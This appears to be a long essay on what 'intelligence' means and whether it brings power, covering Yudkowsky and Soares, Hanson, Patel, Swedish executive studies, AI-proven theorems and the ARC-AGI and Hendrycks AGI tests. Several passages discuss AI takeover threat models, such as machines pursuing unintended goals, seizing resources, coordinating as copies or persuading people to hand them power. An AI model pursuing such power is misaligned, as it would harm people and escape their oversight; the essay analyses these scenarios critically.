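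In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, describe intelligence as predicting what will happen and steering, which means finding the actions that bring about a chosen result. An online supplement to the book, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, answers the complaint about definitions. It argues that a person in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry. Likewise, if machines covered the Earth with their own infrastructure and boiled the oceans with waste heat, people would die whatever anyone called the machines' ability. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2008, arguing that calling an AI "not really intelligent" would not save anyone if it wiped out humanity.

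Yudkowsky and Soares therefore use the word "intelligence" for the capabilities, whatever goes on inside the machine, and argue for the danger in other chapters. They claim that sufficiently capable machines would pursue ends of their own that nobody intended, that the machines would achieve those ends better by taking resources people need to survive, and that they could build their own infrastructure and quickly make the world uninhabitable. None of these claims contains the word "intelligence", so the substitution test does not change them, and any of them could be false. Critics who call the argument circular because of its definition are wrong about this version.

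The definition doesn't support the argument either. If superintelligence means being radically capable at steering the world, then a superintelligence could build factories by definition. It remains an open question whether the machines developers are training will become superintelligent in that sense, and higher test scores alone can't settle it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend treating "intelligence" as a label for a natural phenomenon that nobody understands well yet, the "something about human brains" that lets people build particle accelerators and run military campaigns when chimpanzees can't. Unlike a label for the capability itself, a label for whatever produces it suggests that there is one such thing, or at least a few things that belong together, and that developers could give a machine much more of it.

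### Betterness

Hanson doubts that any such thing exists. In his blog post "The Betterness Explosion" (2011), which Arjun Panickssery reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, he asks readers to imagine that somebody discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer, sexier, harder-working and better at improving the theory. After a few rounds of improvement, they start a better business, win elections or raise a better army. Soon they own or rule the world, so it becomes very important that they are nice.

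Nobody worries about a "betterness" explosion, because "betterness" sums up what people want and probably doesn't correspond to anything a theory could describe. Hanson complains that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" in nearly the same way, to mean being mentally better. He argues that an intelligent thing has many useful abilities, not one ability called intelligence. Improving many of them at once is hard unless something has been holding them all back, as when a drugged person sobers up. In another post in the collection, he compares minds to cities, which work well because people got thousands of details right and which nobody improves with a single flash of insight.

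Substituting Hanson's word turns "An intelligent machine would make itself more intelligent" into "a machine that is better at mental tasks would make itself better at mental tasks". This is plausible for the task of designing AI systems, but gains there need not spread to persuading voters or running a war, and anyone who expects them to spread has to explain why.

A theory of betterness would have to cover tea, cars and spouses, which have nothing in common except that people want them to be good. Mental abilities, by contrast, may share machinery, such as memory or learning, that somebody could improve once for all of them. The correlations between mental tests are compatible with this, though mutualism could also explain them. Developers also don't need a theory, since they can change a program, test it and keep what works. They have made language models better at translation, programming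 and mathematics together by training them on more data with more computing power, so Hanson's claim that broad improvement is very hard now looks much less plausible. His doubts that one machine could race ahead within days or weeks are less affected, since these improvements took years and several companies made them at about the same time.

Hanson also observes that most firms, cities and nations are more powerful and "yes smarter" than most individuals. This is clearly right under a dominance definition, because a large company can steer the world more than any of its employees could alone. So something can be better than any individual at getting its way and still be subject to laws, competitors and voters. Hanson thinks a machine could escape such checks if it became more powerful than the rest of the world put together, which is a much higher standard than being more powerful than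 one person.

### The president and the physicists

In May 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Legg, ran into a known problem with the informal definition. Patel (2026) writes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that when someone asked him what intelligence was, he answered that it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Vinding had used politicians in a similar way years earlier.

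The example shows that the definition is far from ordinary usage, which by Carnap's standards is a drawback but not a refutation. The example also depends on Stalin's control of the Soviet Union. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, he would not have his party, police and army, and without them he might do no better than many others.

Patel concludes that power comes more from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work with you than from intelligence, if intelligence means something like manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. Trump, he argues, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and that government gives him authority. The most powerful people don't have the most of this kind of intelligence, and "the physicists are not running the world". Patel suspects that extreme power may be even less correlated with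 it than with height, though he gives no figures for either. In his view, games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. He adds that developers are making AI systems smarter by training them on particular valuable tasks, such as coding, which have little to do with power based on authority and trust.

One reader asked in reply whether ten more IQ points would make Trump more effective, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If power also depends on charisma, ambition and willingness to take risks, the most powerful people won't be the most intelligent, but intelligence may still matter a lot.

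A simple calculation supports this reply. Suppose power depends equally on four unrelated traits, including intelligence, and all of them follow bell curves. Intelligence then correlates 0.5 with power. The most powerful person in a population of a million would on average have an IQ of about 136, but some 8,000 people would score higher, and many of them would be physicists with almost no power. Patel's observation about the most powerful people is therefore what we should expect if intelligence matters as much as any other trait. We should also expect it if intelligence hardly matters, so deciding between the two requires data on leaders' IQ scores.

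The calculation assumes that the traits add up, so that a lot of one can make up for a lack of another. If they multiply instead, someone nobody trusts has no influence, however clever they are. A machine might start out in that position, with enormous ability and no authority. It would have to earn trust, do without it, or receive authority from people who find it useful. Patel argues that skill at coding doesn't give a machine a politician's skills and drives, though he doesn't deny that a machine could have them.

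Patel also applies his argument to groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had a great many people like him and built an empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals but strongly correlated with how well nations do. The proposed explanation is that smarter societies cooperate and save more. Estimates of national IQ are contested, and good schools and health care may raise both scores and incomes, so the correlation is weak evidence about causes. Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and that no single AI will outthink the world.

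The example of Britain can also support the other side. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Patel pointed out that a capable model can run as thousands of nearly identical copies. People need leaders because planning, technical knowledge and the ability to direct others are spread over different individuals, whereas one machine might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Thousands of cooperating copies resemble Trevithick's Britain much more than they resemble Trevithick. Patel could answer that British engineers relied on British law, credit and shipping, and that the copies would need something similar.

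The reply is weaker where it relies on the word "intelligence", as in the claim that communities with greater "collective intelligence", given the opportunity, will generally succeed at the expense of others. This is almost a tautology if collective intelligence means a group's ability to get its way. The claims about copying and about combining skills pass the substitution test because they name properties that researchers can look for. Patel's claim that authority and trust matter more than cleverness passes for the same reason. Patel and his critic therefore disagree about facts, chiefly whether copies would work together better than people do and whether they could gain authority or manage without it.

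### A definition worth 100 billion dollars

Companies have defined machine intelligence by its economic value. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is in effect a definition by test scores, with employers and customers choosing the tests. It leaves out unpaid activities, such as raising one's own children. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and the list of tasks changes with the economy. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and machines such as tractors and combine harvesters now do most of that work better than people can, but nobody considers those machines AGI.

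For some years, under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the successive versions of this clause. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that under an unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

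Profit has one advantage over Yudkowsky's ratio: it is revenue minus costs, so it accounts for all the resources used in a single unit. But it relies on market prices, which Yudkowsky had refused to do, and this has drawbacks. If a competitor gave away an equally good system, OpenAI's could lose its ability to make a profit and would then stop being AGI, even though the program hadn't changed. A system that only placed advertisements could qualify as AGI if it earned enough. The apparent forecast that AGI will be enormously profitable becomes true by definition. The threshold makes more sense as a contract term, because profits are easier to check than general intelligence.

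In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026 they stated that the contractual definition and the procedure were unchanged. Under a further amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft keeps a license until 2032, though no longer an exclusive one, and OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

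## Do the more intelligent dominate? Evidence from apes, executives and politicians

If intelligence means a score on mental tests and power means the range of goals someone could achieve from their present position, then whether intelligence brings power is an empirical question, and researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on it.

### Brains, hands and culture

Writers on AI risk often argue that people control what happens to much stronger animals because people are more intelligent, so a machine more intelligent than people would control what happens to people. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts the premise. She points out that elephants are far cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. She also compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while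 Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is less intelligent but has far more power, because he inherited what millions of others had worked out and lives among people who cooperate with him.

People may have built up that inheritance because their brains are better at everything, or because they are unusually good at learning from one another. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these explanations in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half, too young for reading, arithmetic or school to have affected them. Ten tasks dealt with the physical world (space, quantities and causes) and six with the social world (learning from others, communicating, and working out what others see or want).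 If human brains were better at everything, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Keeping track of a reward that changes places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to work out where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
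| **Social tasks, average** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but did about twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from others. In their account, children use these skills to absorb what their group knows, and so later overtake apes at physical problems too.

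The size of the social gap depends partly on how one averages the scores. The demonstration task had only three trials but makes up a third of the social average. Without it, the children would average about 69 percent and the chimpanzees about 49, a lead of 20 points instead of 38. Herrmann and colleagues also note that the children did better on three of the four tasks about causes. People might therefore have a general talent for understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

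Later results make it doubtful that the battery measures everything a large brain is good for. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Defining animal intelligence by this kind of battery would mean calling a raven about as intelligent as a chimpanzee.

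Vinding attributes human dominance to hands, vocal cords, upright gait and culture as well as the brain. He thinks history could have gone differently if other animals had been better equipped. Lions with powerful enough armour, for example, might have killed people in large numbers. The conversation he was responding to, between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, contains a reply to this argument. Brains may have to pass a threshold of intelligence before their owners can benefit from culture at all, and only human brains have passed it. On this view, tools and knowledge amplify the advantage of being more intelligent rather than replace it.

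The experiment supports the reply for apes. Chimpanzees have capable hands and were better than the children at using a stick, but nine times out of ten they failed to solve a problem just after being shown how. They lacked a mental ability, but it was a rather specific one, not a greater amount of whatever helps with puzzles about space and quantity. Vinding also accepts that the human brain is necessary for what people have achieved, and denies only that it is sufficient, as in the case of Alice, whose brain was better than Bob's but got her just a pot of water.

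If people owe their position to shared knowledge, a machine would need that knowledge too. Language models get a great deal of it from their training text, although some of it, such as customs and practical skills, may not be written down. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing such knowledge and at coordinating with one another. But Bob also depends on employers who pay him, courts that recognize his rights and people who listen to him, and people can deny a machine all of these things.

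### Executives, politicians and top earners

Sweden offers unusually good evidence about individuals, because for decades its army tested nearly every man at about age eighteen, before anyone knew who would become powerful. A written test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial problems and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility. Economists call this rating "non-cognitive ability".

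Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, linked the results for 1.3 million men to their later careers. About 26,000 of the men had become chief executives. The paper's ratios imply that about 145 of them ran large companies, with assets of more than 10 billion kronor ($1.3 billion).

| Trait at eighteen | Share of all men whom the median large-company executive exceeded | Weight in becoming chief executive of a company of any size | Rough correlation with reaching the top of a large company |
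|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cognitive ability | 92% | 58% | 0.36 |
| Cognitive ability | 83% | 31% | 0.24 |
| Height | 74% | 12% | 0.16 |

Among Swedish executives, power is correlated more with intelligence than with height, although Dwarkesh Patel suspected that extreme power is correlated even less with abstract intelligence than with height. By the weights Adams and colleagues calculated, an extra centimetre counted for as much as about 0.9 IQ points, so a man would have had to be about 11 centimetres taller to make up for 10 points of IQ. But the interview rating counted for nearly twice as much as cognitive ability, which fits Patel's broader claim that power comes mostly from getting people to trust you and work with you. The rating may partly reflect cognitive ability, because the psychologists knew the men's test results when they gave it.

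This evidence may not apply to presidents and dictators, whom Patel had in mind. None of the Swedish researchers had scores for heads of government, and the qualities a board of directors looks for may differ from those that help someone rise in a ruling party.

The figures help show whether intelligence matters as much as other traits or hardly at all, which Patel's examples left open. The large-company executives were about one in 9,000 of the men tested. If becoming one had depended equally on four unrelated traits, including intelligence, their average IQ would have been about 130. The median executive's was about 114. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 between intelligence and success in business, instead of the 0.5 that four equal traits would give. The estimates in the last column of the table come from the same calculation, which assumes bell curves and that every man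 was trying to run a large company. Many were not, so the true correlations are probably somewhat higher.

Adams and colleagues stress that for every large-company executive, more than 100 other managers had a better combination of the three traits than the median executive but never got such a job. Much of this ratio reflects how few of these jobs exist. Even if boards had hired only the most gifted men in the country, thousands of others who were nearly as gifted would have missed out. The more informative findings are that half of the executives fell outside the top 5 percent of men on the combined traits, and that the traits accounted for only about a tenth of the executives' extra pay.

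*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same army tests and found that average cognitive scores rose at each stage of a political career, from unsuccessful candidates to local councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84, equivalent to IQs of about 110 and 113. Family background explains only part of this, because the gap between elected politicians and their own brothers was 70 percent as large as the gap between elected politicians and the population.

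However, people with higher scores do not always have more power. Swedish municipalities employ a fifth of the country's workforce, and Dal Bó and colleagues note that people commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, though members of parliament have higher scores. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores of the professions compared. Academic economists and political scientists came next, and the political scientists scored higher than the politicians, but both groups had among the lowest interview ratings.

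Researchers disagree about whether cognitive ability keeps rising with pay among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that among 59,000 Swedish men, ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) found the opposite among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, where ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. An earlier note on the Finnish data, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), compared Finland with Sweden and found that the two curves look remarkably similar for the lower nine-tenths of earners but then diverge, which Terviö could not explain.

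The Marginal Revolution post *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) links the Finnish and Norwegian findings to the claim that the very top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart. The data offer only limited support for this. Terviö found that the average score among the top 1 percent of Finnish earners was at about the 80th percentile, so roughly one man in five scored at least that high. The very top performers are a much smaller group and may be different. Pay is also an imperfect guide to power, since Swedish mayors earn much less than executives of medium-sized firms with the same scores.

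### From people to machines

The correlations among people are positive but modest, and it is hard to infer from them what a machine would gain from intelligence. One reason is that people choose their careers. Physicists don't run the world partly because few of them try to. Of the Swedish men whose traits were better than the median large-company executive's, only a third were in management, and many of the others worked in fields such as engineering, IT, medicine and teaching. Comparing people's scores with their positions therefore doesn't distinguish those who couldn't get power from those who didn't want it.

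Comparing only people who have already succeeded can also hide the value of intelligence. Suppose a company scores its staff out of ten for cleverness and out of ten for handling people, and promotes anyone with a total of at least 12. A manager with 4 for cleverness must have at least 8 for handling people, while one with 9 for cleverness needs only 3. Among those promoted, the cleverest will tend to be worse with people. Cleverness may then seem to bring no further advantage, even though it helped many of them get promoted. This kind of selection could explain the Swedish plateau, though we would then expect one in Finland and Norway too.

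Developers train models partly to get high scores, so a model can score very high without the qualities that tend to accompany a high score in people. Among Swedish conscripts, cognitive scores correlated 0.34 with the interview ratings, so part of a clever man's success may come from his steadiness or initiative. A model with the same score may have neither, though it may have advantages that no conscript had, such as speed.

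The limited range of human ability could make intelligence look less important than it is. The conscripts all had human brains, so one might expect intelligence to matter far more when the differences are larger. Grace doubts that people are so alike. In chess, the best and worst players differ by about 2,000 points on the Elo scale, while the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. Computers took about forty years to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to world-champion level in 1997.

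On the Elo scale, a lead of 2,000 points means the weaker player can expect to win about one point in 100,000. The range of human skill is therefore wide enough to make the result of a chess match almost certain. Grace reports that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. That gap is much smaller than the one between the best and worst chess players, and she adds that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She thinks money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness also matter, and she knows of no reason why a lead in intelligence should eventually outweigh a lack of all these.

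Chess players, however, start with equal pieces and cannot invent new ones. A machine far more intelligent than any person might find ways to get money and allies that no one has thought of. Correlations among people neither rule this out nor give us reason to expect it.

Grace's argument is stronger when the machine is only somewhat cleverer than the cleverest person. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. A single machine a little better than von Neumann would speed up such a project but could not do the work of everyone on it. Whether machines could outdo a whole society depends on how much thinking they do in total, which depends on how many there are and how fast they run.

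### Machines that prove theorems

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems reached the top of an intellectual field. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported in "The Mathocalypse" that on October 6 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate the answers to many optimization problems. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In early November, a system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups" (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). Lean has certified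 the proof, and human experts have read and understood it, as Aaronson (November 2026) reported in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!". The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI the same month.

In 2022 Grace used an imaginary case to show how much even a small lead could matter in mathematics. Suppose several people can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. A machine that solves a 10 is only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet it has done something that humanity as a whole could not. Building a bomb is different, because thousands of people of ordinary ability can combine their efforts.

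The systems that found these proofs gained no power by doing so. They hold no office, own nothing and employ nobody. Companies run them, and OpenAI decided when to publish its proofs. Grace had expected AI systems in general to be in a similar position, since people would own them and collect the proceeds of their work.

If hard mathematics is the test of intelligence, the more intelligent party does not always get its way. Someone who defines intelligence as getting one's way could reply that a system without influence was never very intelligent, but would then have to say that proving a famous conjecture shows very little intelligence. A more careful defender could say that the system would get its way if it had the same resources as people, but nobody has tested this.

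These systems' lack of power is weak evidence about systems that are more capable or have more freedom. Their operators set them to prove theorems, not to gain influence, and mathematical skill may be little help in gaining it. Vinding calls von Neumann a mathematical genius of the highest rank, but thinks a bid for world domination under his leadership would probably have failed. A machine that was as good at persuasion, strategy and making money as these systems are at mathematics would be a different case, as would one that could spend money and sign contracts on its own behalf.

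It is also early to judge. The Swedish conscripts had no power at eighteen either, and those who came to run large companies typically did so decades later, after other people had promoted them. AI systems could gain power the same way if companies and governments let them make more and more decisions because they make them well. Grace imagines a future in which AI systems have no property or vote and most people are suspicious of them, but they speak so persuasively that people are constantly at risk of handing them power anyway.

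## Tests for artificial general intelligence: ARC and the ten-ability battery

Anyone who could prove the Unique Games Conjecture could presumably also learn an unfamiliar board game in an afternoon, but nobody can assume the same of a machine. The AI researcher François Chollet explained why in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), seven years before machines proved such theorems. Nobody is born knowing chess, so people who play it well must have learned it, using an ability that would also have let them learn other things. Their skill at chess is evidence of that ability, but a chess program's skill is not, because programmers can write one that never learns anything else.

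Chollet argued that developers can make a system skilled at any task by building in their own knowledge or training it on enough examples. A very skilful system may therefore fail at unfamiliar tasks. He concluded that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, not skill itself. To judge a system's intelligence, we have to know what knowledge it started with, how much experience it has had, how many kinds of task it can learn, and how much those tasks differ from anything it has encountered before.

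Suppose two programs become equally good at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. The first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, unless its programmers wrote the strategy into it beforehand. Memorizing an answer key is enough to qualify as intelligent under Boring's definition but not under Chollet's.

Under this definition, "a more intelligent machine would defeat us" becomes "a machine that needs less experience than we do to learn new skills would defeat us", which isn't a tautology. But the definition leaves out skills that a system already has. A machine that learned hacking only after millions of examples could do a lot of damage without being intelligent in Chollet's sense.

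### Coloured grids

Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured cells. One rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a technology company's account of its own experiment, gives two examples of such rules, moving objects as if gravity pulled them and removing everything but the largest shape. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing answers does not help. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical, so well-read test-takers have no advantage.

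Programs did poorly on the test for years, and the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the puzzles. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of thirty seconds. The best competition entries solved 24 percent of these in 2025 and 91 percent in 2026.

The foundation questions such scores. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how developers can prepare a model for puzzles that are meant to be new to it. They have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on its successful reasoning, and they can repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Its testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think some puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning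 ARC or saying which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code.

Cognizant's experiment shows how little computing the skill now requires. Its researchers trained a model with only 75 million adjustable numbers on nothing but ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip, and it solved about 76 percent of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A person who did as well could also follow a recipe or plan a journey, but this model can only fill in grids, and it solved just 17 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Chollet's argument therefore applies to his own test, since developers can produce skill at the original ARC puzzles by training a model specifically for them.

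### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to achieve it. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

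To score each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a fairly good human player needed by the number the machine needed, then squares the result. If the person took 10 moves, a machine that took 20 gets (10/20)², or 25 percent, and one that took 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the first results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. This guarantees that people can solve each game, much as the average IQ is 100 by design, but not that a typical person can solve them all. The foundation also tries to make its tests "easy for humans, hard for AI", in the words of its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The gap at launch was real, but the designers had looked for a task that would make it large.

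The models scored low because they mostly failed to finish the games, not because they used too many moves to finish them. The testers stop a machine once it has used five times as many moves as the human baseline, and a level finished just before that limit still earns about 4 percent. The best model at launch averaged 0.5 percent.

Scores then rose quickly. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Decoder, 2026) covers the jump in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) covers the one in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) covers the results the foundation released on December 4.

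| Model | Reported in | Standard setup | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The two columns of scores differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it retains only the notes it saves. Under OpenAI's settings, it also retains its hidden reasoning. A person who forgot everything after each move except what they had written in a notebook would probably play worse too. But the standard setup gives every developer's model the same conditions, which makes the models easier to compare.

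Chollet allows general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software written for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). An early experiment supports this distinction. Researchers at Duke University wrote software to help models play, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 percent on another. The researchers therefore deserve much of the credit for the first result, just as Block's programmers deserved the credit for his machine's puns.

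### Efficient with what?

By counting moves, the foundation follows Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency, but it counts only one resource. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and needed on average about half as many moves. ARC Prize reports that this run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $20 a game. So although the machine was more efficient than people in moves, it cost about fifteen times as much per game. Yudkowsky had the same trouble when he tried to divide optimization power by the resources used.

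The foundation counts moves only from a model's first contact with a game, so the score also leaves out experience before the test. Chollet's definition requires us to allow for everything a system has already seen, and a language model has seen more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. The foundation tries to compensate by keeping most of the games secret and making them unlike existing video games, so that earlier training should be of little use. People also arrive with years of experience moving objects around, and nobody knows how to measure that and a model's training on a common scale.

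### What a pass means

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). But *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that ARC Prize, which makes the test, called the result a step change but not proof of AGI, because the test's games are bounded and always respond to a move in the same way, whereas real tasks are open-ended.

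They had made this caveat before their test was beaten. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* (2026) quotes Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3, as saying that a pass would not mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident it hadn't as long as the test remained unsolved. Turing took the opposite view of his own game, treating a pass as proof of thought and drawing no conclusion from a failure.

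Donkers's position follows from the foundation's definition of AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A machine fails to meet this definition if there is even one game that people can learn and it can't, but success at 135 games doesn't prove that it meets the definition, because "any skill" covers indefinitely many others. However, failure on a game is good evidence only if the test is set up properly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent when the testers discarded its reasoning after every move, and 38.3 percent when its reasoning was preserved.

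### Ten abilities at ten percent each

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues focus on breadth instead of novelty. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from correlations between people's scores on mental tests. The theory has the common factor at the top, a number of broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

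The battery covers ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes up to 10 percent to an "AGI score", and a system that reaches 100 percent counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent.

This is a test definition like Boring's, but it is harder to adjust to suit a particular system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI against fixed criteria, rates it highly for breadth because psychologists had worked out its structure before anyone applied it to machines. Developers can't quietly drop an ability after seeing that their model lacks it. The paper marks the definition down for not saying whether performing well when prompted is enough, and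 notes that the battery doesn't require a system to carry its abilities over to new conditions. Chollet could object that developers might raise most of the ten scores one at a time by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge for each ability.

Other critics object to averaging the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that excellence in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Suppose one system scores 90 percent on every ability, while another scores 100 percent on nine and zero on storing memories. Both get an AGI score of 90 percent. If we instead multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, the first system would still get 90 percent, but the second would get zero. The choice of average affects how we measure progress but not which systems count as AGI, because with either average a system can reach 100 percent only by scoring 100 percent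 on all ten abilities.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that many models could not retain anything new between sessions and relied on very long inputs or looking things up. He doubts that such a system can be called generally intelligent. Yet people with severe amnesia can hold a conversation, solve puzzles and score normally on IQ tests, and hardly anyone would call them unintelligent, though they find it very hard to hold down a job or live alone. Memory may therefore matter more to what a system can achieve over months than to whether we call it intelligent.

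Requiring a full score would also rule out some people. Someone deaf from birth would lose the points for hearing, and someone who never went to school would lose those for reading and writing, yet both have general intelligence in any ordinary sense. The battery reasonably describes what a well-educated adult can do, but a machine could fall short of it and still be as general as many human beings.

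### Choosing the abilities

The psychologists' theory does not determine which abilities to include. One version lists sixteen broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and bodily movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but bases half of its generality score on sensing and movement. A program that reasoned and wrote perfectly but could not control a body would score at most 50 percent on that scale. It could score 100 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale if it also had the memory, hearing and other abilities they require.

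The two groups disagree about what is worth counting, not necessarily about what a machine can do, so no experiment could show which scale is right. Leaving out physical abilities suits someone interested in office work but would seem strange to a nurse or a bricklayer. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, since nobody has discovered that speed is exactly as important as knowledge, or that the ability to comfort a child should count for nothing while mathematics counts for a tenth of the total.

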